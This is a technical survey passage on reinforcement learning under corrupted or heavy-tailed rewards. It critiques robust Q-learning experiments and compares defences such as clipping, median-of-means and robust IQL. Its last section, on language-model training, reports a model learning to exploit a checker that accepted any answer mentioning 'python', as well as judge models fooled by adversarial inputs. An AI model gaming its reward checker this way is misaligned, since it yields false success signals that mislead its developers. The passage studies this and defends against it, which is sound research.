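Maity and Mitra's 2024 algorithm trims the complete reward history of every state-action pair in every round. With 250 pairs and a million rounds, it stores 250 million rewards, or 2 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. If it recomputes each estimate from scratch, it reads 1 + 2 + … + T rewards per pair over T rounds, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ in total. At a billion reads per second, this takes about 35 hours, not counting the sorting.

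Robust Async-Q needs far less memory and computation because it receives one reward per step. Storing the rewards from the same million steps takes 8 megabytes, and 250 lists that grow to 4,000 rewards each require about 2 billion reads.

A balanced search tree that stores the count and sum of the rewards below each node avoids re-sorting a list each time it grows. It can insert a reward, find the cut-offs and return the same clipped average in a number of operations proportional to log M. A simpler option is to recompute the estimate only when a list has grown by 10 percent. This cuts the total number of reads for a list of N rewards from about N²/2 to about 11N, and the statistical error is at most about 5 percent larger than it would be if the estimate were recomputed after every reward.

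Median of means with buckets of a fixed size saves memory because it stores only one average per full bucket, so buckets of 20 reduce memory twentyfold. The trimmed mean takes its cut-offs from one half of the data and its average from the other, so the learner could set the cut-offs from a fixed number of early rewards, discard those rewards, and then keep only a running sum and a count of clipped rewards. Memory per pair then stays constant, but the cut-offs never improve, and a burst of false rewards in the early phase does permanent damage.

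Maity and Mitra leave memory savings for both Robust Async-Q and the batch method to future work, and suggest using Yao and Sundaram's online estimator.

### Old data when rewards drift

All the theorems assume that each pair's genuine rewards always come from the same distribution. If the mean changes slowly by v per visit, the average of the last N rewards lags behind the current mean by about vN/2. In ordinary Q-learning with step size α, the reward term lags by only about v/α, because each update reduces the weight of older rewards.

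Sudden changes are worse, because robust estimators handle the new rewards as if they were corrupted. Suppose the rewards for a pair are close to 1 for 10,000 visits and close to 5 after that. The table shows each method's estimate of the mean reward after the change.

| Visits since the change | Ordinary update, α = 0.01 | Plain average of all rewards | Trimmed mean, 12% at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
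| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 80,000 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The trimmed mean does not respond to the change until the new rewards make up 12 percent of the list, which takes about 1,400 visits. It fully reflects the new rewards only when the old ones make up less than 12 percent, after about 73,000 visits. The error in Q* can be up to 1/(1−γ) times the error in the table.

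The obvious remedy is to keep only the last w rewards for each pair. If the mean drifts by v per visit, a longer window reduces the estimate's noise, which is about σ/√w, but increases its lag, which is vw/2. The two errors are equal at w = (2σ/v)^(2/3). For a drift of 0.0001σ per visit, that is about 740 visits, well below the 7,900 that the proof's trimming formula requires. A user would have to trim less than the formula specifies, or use the longer window and accept a lag of about 0.4σ. BR-Async-Q already has a window, because it discards its lists after each epoch.

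A window also makes attacks in bursts more dangerous. An adversary who is allowed to falsify 1 percent of 100,000 rewards and can choose when to do so can falsify 1,000 in a row, enough to fill a window of 740.

### The published experiments

Maity and Mitra test all but the 2024 one of their four algorithms. One test uses heavy-tailed but clean rewards, and the rest include false rewards. The baseline is always the ordinary version of the algorithm.

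| Environment | States × actions | False rewards | ε | Robust learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid world | 25 × 10 | Shifted by −10⁴ or −10³ | 0.001 to 0.01 | Robust Async-Q and the reward-agnostic variant |
| Medium grid world | 50 × 20 | Shifted by −10⁵ | 0.001 to 0.01 | Robust Async-Q |
| Large grid world | 100 × 50 | Shifted by −10ᵗ at step t | 0.001 to 0.01 | Reward-agnostic variant, p = 3 |
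| FrozenLake | 64 × 4 | −10 to −10⁹ for reaching the goal | 0.1 to 0.3 | Robust Async-Q |
| CliffWalking | 48 × 4 | +10 to +10⁵ for stepping off the cliff | 0.1 to 0.3 | Reward-agnostic variant, p = 3 |
| Taxi | 500 × 6 | −10 to −10⁶ for a correct drop-off | 0.1 to 0.3 | Robust Async-Q |
| Batch grid world | 100 × 40 | −10⁶ or −10⁸, and random next states | 0.001 to 0.2 | BR-Async-Q |
| Policy evaluation | 100 states, 10 features | Shifted by 100/ε | Includes 0.001 and 0.01 | Robust-TD |

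#### Grid worlds

In the grid worlds, Maity and Mitra find large errors for ordinary Q-learning, while the robust learners settle near Q*. They plot the errors, averaged over 100 runs, but don't tabulate them. The error of ordinary Q-learning can still be calculated. In the small grid world with ε = 0.01, the attack shifts every mean reward by −100, so with shrinking steps every action value would shift by −100/0.3, or about −333. In the medium grid world, with γ = 0.9, the shift would be −10,000, although no true value exceeds 200.

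The same calculation shows that these tests measure errors in value but reveal little about decisions. The attack shifts all action values by the same amount, so the order of the actions doesn't change. An ordinary learner with shrinking steps would end up with very inaccurate values but an optimal policy. With a constant step, however, individual corrupted rewards would change the order from time to time.

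In the large grid world, the false reward grows tenfold with every step. The largest double-precision number is near 10³⁰⁸, so a plain implementation of ordinary Q-learning would overflow at the first corrupted step after step 308. The robust learner can handle these rewards, which illustrates the theory well, but comparing the two learners here adds nothing to a test with a false reward of −10⁵.

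Another experiment in the small grid world has no adversary, only noise from a scaled Student's t distribution with a variance between 1 and 10. Ordinary Q-learning degrades considerably, but Robust Async-Q remains stable. The difference could come from trimming or from averaging, because the robust learner does both over its whole history, while the ordinary one uses a single reward at a time. Testing a learner that uses the plain average of past rewards would show how much of the gain comes from trimming.

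#### FrozenLake, CliffWalking and Taxi

The other three environments for Q-learning are standard tasks from the Gymnasium library. They are more informative because the attacks target the events that matter. Maity and Mitra add noise to the genuine rewards but do not change the transitions.

In FrozenLake, the learner crosses an 8 × 8 grid with holes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With probability ε, the adversary replaces that reward with a large negative number. The error after 90,000 training episodes is the largest gap between Q* and the true action values of the learned greedy policy, so it reflects how the learner acts. Robust Async-Q stays closer to the optimum than ordinary Q-learning.

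CliffWalking has the opposite attack. Each step gives a reward of −1 and stepping off the cliff gives −100, but with probability ε the adversary reports a large positive reward for the fall. At ε = 0.1, a false reward of 1,000 makes the average reward for falling positive, since 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 1,000 = 10. The learner then collects high rewards in training while learning to step off the cliff. Maity and Mitra therefore freeze the Q-table from time to time and measure the greedy policy's return on the clean task, where the best possible return is about −13. They evaluate Taxi, where a driver gets a reward of 20 for delivering a passenger, in a similar way, running 200 clean episodes after every 100 training episodes. Training lasts 80,000 episodes in both tasks, and the robust learners again do better.

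None of the three tests includes a learner that clips rewards. Without the added noise, clipping to the known range would probably have been enough. In Taxi, for example, uncorrupted rewards lie between −10 and 20. At ε = 0.3, the average clipped reward for a drop-off would be at least 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11, so delivering the passenger would still earn a positive reward on average. The noise makes the right range less obvious, but clipping to a generous guess at the range would have been an easy baseline to add.

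#### The batch method and temporal difference learning

Maity and Mitra test BR-Async-Q with γ = 0.5 and let the adversary replace next states with random ones. The false rewards are again the same constant for every state-action pair. They vary the corruption fractions and the noise, and in a further test they compare epochs of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 steps. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, BR-Async-Q converges to a neighbourhood of Q* in every test.

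Maity and Mitra test Robust-TD with γ = 0.5 and average over only 10 trials. Because the false signal is 100/ε, the average shift in reward is 100 for every ε, compared with genuine rewards between 0 and 5. With ε = 0.001, ordinary TD(0) oscillates widely under a constant step of 0.1 and settles far from the correct weights under a step of 1/t. The squared error of Robust-TD falls to a small region around zero. The size of that region depends on the noise variance, which Maity and Mitra vary between 1 and 5 at ε = 0.01.

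### Where the tests leave the formulas

The FrozenLake, CliffWalking and Taxi experiments all use corruption fractions of at least 0.1, but the trimming formula stops working at 1/24. At ε = 0.1 the trimming level is at least 1.2, so for a half-list of 500 rewards the lower cut-off would be the 600th smallest. Maity and Mitra do not explain how they set the cut-offs for these runs. Any trimming level between 30 and 50 percent would tolerate ε = 0.3, so the good results are plausible. They support a trimmed mean that trims less than the proof requires, which is arguably the version a practitioner would want. In FrozenLake the learner also explores with a policy based on its changing table, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed behaviour policy.

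The batching paper contains a plainer mismatch. Maity and Mitra say they assume an inflated corruption fraction of at most 1/8 throughout, but they run a test with ε = 0.2, for which the inflated fraction is at least 0.3. They do not comment on the discrepancy.

Their epochs are also very short. With 4,000 pairs, the theory's minimum epoch is more than 2 million steps, and correctly ordered cut-offs at ε_R = 0.01 would require about 59 million. The longest epoch they test has 10,000 steps, an average of 2.5 visits per pair. At ε_R = 0.02, about 200 of those rewards are false, and if visits are even, they fall into lists of two or three, where no estimator can recognise them. Only the limit G would limit their effect, but with C = 100 and these settings G is about 1,500, while no true value exceeds 20. So either the experiments used settings other than the printed ones, or the neighbourhood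 of Q* is wide.

### A procedure for testing a robust learner

Very large attacks on every state-action pair are the easiest case for a robust estimator and the hardest for ordinary Q-learning, so the following tests would be fairer.

1. Start with clean data in a simulator where Q* is known. Record the largest error in the table and the return of the greedy policy on the clean task. Include a learner that uses the plain average of past rewards, to separate the benefit of pooling from the benefit of trimming.
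2. Vary the size of the false rewards from one standard deviation upwards. If genuine rewards are Gaussian, a trimmed mean that trims 12 percent at each end raises everything more than about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean to the same cut-off, so −10⁴ and −10⁹ are the same test. Small attacks can reverse the ranking. For exponential rewards and ε = 0.01, the limit of ordinary Q-learning is more accurate than the trimmed mean unless the false rewards are at least about ten times the mean reward.
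3. Hide the attack inside the normal range and aim it at a decision. Replace rewards for the best action with low values that genuine rewards sometimes take, and rewards for the second-best action with high ones. Include an action with a rare payoff, which heavy trimming can erase without any adversary.
4. Spend the whole budget on the least visited pair, and in another run on one continuous burst. The guarantees for a single stream don't cover either attack, so the point is to find out how bad the damage is.
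5. Supply a wrong ε, for instance a quarter of the true value and four times the true value. At a true value of 0.01 the larger guess is 0.04, where the formula asks for 150,000 visits per pair.
6. Count how often the threshold changes an estimate after the burn-in. It should almost never do so. Plot the worst runs as well as the average, as Maity and Mitra do for Taxi, because a guarantee with δ = 0.05 allows five failures in a hundred runs.
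7. Compare everything with ordinary Q-learning on clipped rewards.

The last comparison, with clipping, is the hardest for a robust estimator to beat. In the small grid world, clipping rewards to the range from −10 to 20 leaves a margin of at least three standard deviations around every mean reward. At ε = 0.01, the attack can then shift a mean reward by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and an action value by at most 0.67. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, clipping itself adds almost no error. Clipping would therefore reduce the lasting error from 333 to less than 1 with one line of code and no stored history. A robust estimator has to improve on that to justify its extra code and storage.

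## Compare with other defences against bad rewards

Robust Q-learning keeps a list of past rewards for every state-action pair. The lists take memory and help only if the learner returns to the same pair many times. Other defences limit the size of each update, filter a recorded dataset, or change the loss used to train a neural network. Several come from work on rewards that are heavy-tailed but genuine, and those defences can fail when an adversary chooses the false values.

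### Limit each update instead of storing rewards

*Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) uses features to estimate the value of a fixed policy, as Robust-TD does, but its learner stores no rewards. At step t, the learner computes the ordinary temporal difference update and skips it if its length exceeds a radius bₜ. The paper calls this clipping, although the learner never shortens an update. The learner also keeps its weights within a distance ρ of zero and returns their average over the run.

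This method allows wilder rewards than the robust algorithms in earlier sections. It requires only that the average of |reward|^(1+p) is finite for some p above 0 and at most 1, so when p is below 1 the variance can be infinite. Let u bound the same average for the length of the update. With bₜ = (ut)^(1/(1+p)) and T independent samples, the expected squared error in the values is at most

6ρu^(1/(1+p)) / ( (1−γ) T^(p/(1+p)) ),

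provided that the features can represent the true values exactly. At p = 1 this shrinks as 1/√T. If no feature is redundant, a radius of bₜ = t with shrinking steps improves the rate to T^(−p), or log T/T at p = 1. In a simulation with 256 states and noise of infinite variance, ordinary TD learning often made extremely large errors, while the version with a radius stayed accurate on the same rewards.

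Skipping large genuine updates causes a bias of up to u/bₜᵖ, which disappears only if the radius bₜ grows without limit. These results therefore need a growing radius, but it also admits ever larger false rewards. Suppose p = 1, the average squared reward is 1 and ρ = 4.5. Then u = (1 + 2 × 4.5)² = 100 and bₜ = 10√t, so the radius is 10,000 by step 1,000,000. If 1 percent of the rewards are false and just small enough to pass, they shift the average observed reward by almost 100, while the theorem assumes that mean rewards lie between −1 and 1. The proof relies on genuine outliers becoming rarer as they get larger, which need not be true of false rewards.

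The radius should stop growing when rewards may be corrupted. As with clipping rewards at a fixed distance from the mean, the best constant radius b balances two sources of bias, u/b and εb, which gives b = √(u/ε). In the example this is 100, which the growing radius passes at step 100. Even with this constant radius, the bias can reach 2√(uε) = 2, twice the largest possible mean reward, because u covers the value estimates as well as the reward. If the learner limits only the reward, u falls to 1, and the same calculation gives a limit of 10 and a bias of 0.2.

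When rewards are corrupted, a fixed limit on the reward is better than a growing limit on the update. The growing limit is better when the data are clean but the variance may be infinite, a case that the guarantees for robust Q-learning exclude. If some rewards are corrupted and the variance is also infinite, the unavoidable error is of order ε^(p/(1+p)) (see the section on lower bounds). At ε = 0.01, this is 0.22 for p = 1/2, compared with 0.1 for finite variance.

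### Learn from a recorded dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed dataset of transitions and cannot try anything new. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applies median of means to whole value functions in this setting. The method splits the recorded episodes into K parts, runs an existing algorithm on each part, and takes the median of the K estimates for each state-action pair. The learner can instead take a lower quantile, which makes it cautious about actions with few records, because the K estimates tend to disagree there.

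With K = 8 log(2/δ), rounded up, the error of Zhu and colleagues' policy evaluation method shrinks as n^(−p/(1+p)) in the number n of transitions, again without requiring a finite variance. The bound is inversely proportional to an eigenvalue that measures how well the data cover the features, so it is useless when coverage is very poor. In experiments, they added heavy-tailed noise to standard datasets. Taking the median of the K estimates improved an existing algorithm's score by 30 percent on one simulated-robot dataset and by 200 percent in a kitchen task. Averaging the estimates did not help, which suggests that the gain comes from the median and not from combining several learners.

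The method does not carry over to corrupted data. At δ = 0.01 there are 43 parts, so 22 false records in 22 different parts are enough to control the median, however large the dataset is. Under Huber contamination with ε = 0.01 and 10,000 transitions, each part has about 233 transitions, and about 90 percent of the parts contain at least one false record. Most parts stay clean only if they have fewer than 70 transitions, which is plenty for averaging the rewards of one state-action pair but usually far too few for learning a value function.

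The median comes too late here, after bootstrapping has spread each false reward through the value function. Robust Q-learning applies its estimator before the false rewards can spread. Zhu and colleagues also found that taking the median inside each iteration worked better than taking it once at the end, but they have no guarantee for learning a policy this way.

#### Robust regression and data coverage

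Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm for corrupted datasets. It works backwards from the last step of an episode, using robust regression at each step to predict the reward plus the value of the next state from d features. Its guarantee holds against the same adversary as in their lower bound for targeted attacks, described earlier. That adversary may falsify states and actions as well as rewards, so the guarantee covers attacks on rarely visited state-action pairs, unlike the guarantees for a single stream of experience.

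The price depends on coverage. Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the clean data, the counterpart of ω in the bound for Robust-TD. If ξ is positive, the loss that remains with unlimited data is of order

(σ + H)H²ε/ξ,

where H is the length of an episode and σ measures the reward noise. The bound contains ε instead of √ε because the analysis assumes sub-Gaussian noise. But like ω, ξ shrinks as features are added, so the loss still grows with their number, and the bound says nothing once ε exceeds ξ. The learner does not need to know ε, provided that the regression method does not.

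Real datasets often leave out many actions. In that case, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the value of state-action pairs that the data covers poorly, and the guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy the user chooses. The possible loss is proportional to √(κε). In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a pair and that pair's share of the data. The learner must know ε, or a close upper bound on it, to set the penalty.

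Zhang and colleagues use a choice between two actions to show that the learner needs to know ε, the fraction of records an adversary can corrupt. Suppose 1 percent of the records are for action A, all with a reward of 1, and the rewards for action B average 0.5. If the data are clean, A is better. If an adversary with ε = 0.01 has replaced every record of A, its true reward may always be 0. A learner that does well on all clean datasets must choose A, so it loses 0.5 if A's true reward is 0. A learner that knows ε = 0.01 can choose B, because the attack can change B's average by only about 0.01. The guarantee reflects this difference, as √(κε) is about 0.1 for the policy that takes B and 1 for the policy that takes A.

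More recent theory extends the problem to other settings. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) covers sparse problems, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers several agents that learn from human judgements.

### Explore under a corruption budget

A learner that chooses its own data can avoid the two-action problem by trying A and B equally often. Each action then supplies half of the data, so the same adversary can falsify at most 2 percent of either action's rewards. Zhang and colleagues point out that the best known lower bound for exploring learners is only of order Hε, without the factor d. When they wrote, no algorithm had matched that bound without extra help. A policy gradient method had come within order √(κε) of the optimum without knowing ε, but it needed a second policy that already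 explored well.

Most work on corrupted exploration measures regret, the total reward that the learner loses during training compared with always following the best policy. The adversary has a budget for the whole run. Maity and Mitra describe the algorithms in this literature as either choosing the action with the highest plausible value or eliminating actions that are clearly worse. Both approaches need a margin of error for each action, and corruption widens it. For a state-action pair with a share ν of the data, one such method adds a term of order Hε/ν to the margin. This is the share ε/ν of the pair's records that a targeted attack can falsify, times the change of about H that each false record can cause. The margin is therefore wide for a rarely tried pair and narrows as the learner tries that pair more often.

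A learner can achieve low regret without accurate value estimates, or the reverse. The coin-tossing forager earns 0.714 per step on average, while a forager that stays at the rich site earns 2. Over 10,000 steps the coin tosser loses about 12,900 in reward, even if its table converges to Q* and it could act optimally afterwards. A low-regret forager would soon stay at the rich site almost all the time, so its estimates for the poor site would remain rough.

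The defences also differ in how much corruption they tolerate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the methods available in 2021 for episodic problems with false rewards and transitions could handle a corrupted fraction of at most order 1/√T over T episodes. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 percent of a million episodes, but only 0.01 percent of 100 million. Robust Q-learning tolerates a fixed fraction however long the run, but at the expense of a lasting error. With a fixed fraction, total regret has to grow in proportion to T, as the lower bound for bandits showed.

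A regret guarantee suits a system whose rewards have real consequences while it learns, such as a live recommendation service. An accuracy guarantee is more useful when training happens in a simulator, or when someone needs the values themselves.

### When no state repeats

Reward lists are unworkable in many problems that call for neural networks. The state of a simulated walking robot consists of joint angles and speeds, which vary continuously, so the same state almost never occurs twice. Each list would contain a single reward, and a robust mean would return that reward unchanged, even if it is corrupted. Keeping a list for each feature, as in Robust-TD, would not easily solve this, because a network's features change during training and the stored products would go out of date.

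*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) makes the network's training robust instead. It starts from implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that learns a policy by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those that seem better than average. A false reward can change the weight of a recorded action, but the policy stays close to the actions in the dataset. Pure imitation ignores rewards, and random corruption lowered its score by only 0.4 percent on average, but its score was already low without corruption.

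Their method, robust IQL, makes three changes. It rescales the states to a common mean and variance, replaces the squared loss with the Huber loss, and trains K value networks instead of two. For an error x and a setting h, the Huber loss is

x²/(2h) if |x| ≤ h, and |x| − h/2 otherwise.

The slope of the Huber loss never exceeds 1, so a target that is off by 1,000 affects the network's update no more than one that is off by h. Choosing h involves the same compromise as choosing the bucket size. The earlier reward is 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1. With h = 1, the estimate that minimises the average loss is 0.11. With h = 9, it is exactly 1, and a Huber adversary with ε = 0.01 can move it only between 0.90 and 1.09.

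Robust IQL trains K value networks to guard against uncertain values. Ordinary IQL trains two and uses the smaller estimate. This helps because the networks disagree more about corrupted records, but when next states are corrupted, taking the minimum can make the values fall without limit. Robust IQL instead uses a chosen quantile of the K estimates, which is less extreme than the minimum.

Yang and colleagues corrupted 30 percent of the records for three simulated robots. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table shows their scores averaged over the three robots.

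| What is false | IQL, random corruption | Robust IQL, random corruption | IQL, adversarial corruption | Robust IQL, adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average over states, actions, rewards and next states | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

The improvement is much larger for false next states than for false rewards. The reward attack is weaker than "adversarial" suggests, because it only reverses the sign of the selected rewards. Reversing a random 30 percent of all rewards multiplies every mean reward by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which leaves the best policy unchanged. An attack that favoured particular actions would have been a harder test.

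The theory is weaker than for tables. Yang and colleagues bound the loss from corruption by a term proportional to √(ζ/N), where N is the number of records and ζ is the sum of the sizes of all the corruptions. A few enormous false rewards make this bound useless, whereas the bounds for robust Q-learning do not depend on the size of the false rewards. A separate result for the Huber loss assumes heavy-tailed noise that averages to zero, but false rewards may not average to zero.

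Two papers build on robust IQL. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), Xu and Chen suspect that corruption leads training to solutions where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. They use an optimiser that favours flatter solutions, and report higher scores than both IQL and robust IQL under random and adversarial corruption. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) lets a learner trained on corrupted records continue learning from new experience.

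### Noisy rewards in language-model training

Developers use rewards from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares the model's answer with an answer key, to train language models to reason. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. GRPO does not use a Bellman update. The same long answer rarely occurs twice, so the natural rewards to pool are those of the different answers in a group.

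Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, replaces the group mean with the median. The model writes one extra answer so that the median is unique, and training ignores the answer that has the median reward. The standard deviation gives way to the median distance from the median. On grade-school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model with groups of two improved from 78.92 to 83.54 percent. With groups of eight the change was only from 84.53 to 84.60. An extra answer without the median gave 79.68 for groups of two, so the median seems to matter. (The paper's tables disagree on whether the median run drew three or four answers, so this comparison may not be exact.)

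The median corrects for chance in small groups, where one unusual reward can shift the mean past the others, but it does not remove false rewards. If the checker accepts a wrong answer in a group where most answers fail, that answer still gets a positive advantage. Trimming would not help either, because a false 1 is identical to a genuine 1. When rewards are 0 or 1, the median distance is also zero in any group of odd size, because more than half of the rewards equal the median. Only a small constant in the formula then prevents division by zero.

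Errors that strike at random mostly weaken the signal. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability ρ₊ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ₋, the average reward is

ρ₊ + Jr, where J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

Subtracting the group mean removes ρ₊, so as long as J is positive, training continues in the right direction, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one of them, reversing the rewards for 40 percent of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.85 to 72.02, but a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

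*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tests the formula on 10,239 coding problems with eight answers each. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker.

A learner that knows the error rates can correct for them instead of looking for outliers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates from held-out data and adjusts the gradient. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points with real reward models. *VIMPO* (2026) more closely resembles robust Q-learning, because rewards enter through the target for a value estimate and do not multiply the policy update directly. With 25 percent of rewards reversed, its training accuracy rose faster than GRPO's, but the test covers only the first 200 training steps.

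None of this protects against an error that the model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. The share of false rewards grows as the model learns the trick, as with the house robot whose sensor failed in the shower, so a robust average gives no protection.

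The defences that helped in such cases added new information about which answers were right. In the same experiment, using a trusted checker on every second step prevented the collapse, although the model kept producing the trigger. In another study, retraining a judge model on inputs that had fooled it reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42, but newly found inputs still fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 percent of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against this kind of error during training, and none of the defences they list uses a trimmed mean or median of means of past rewards. For language models, testing the checker on the model's own answers is therefore a better first step than using a robust average.
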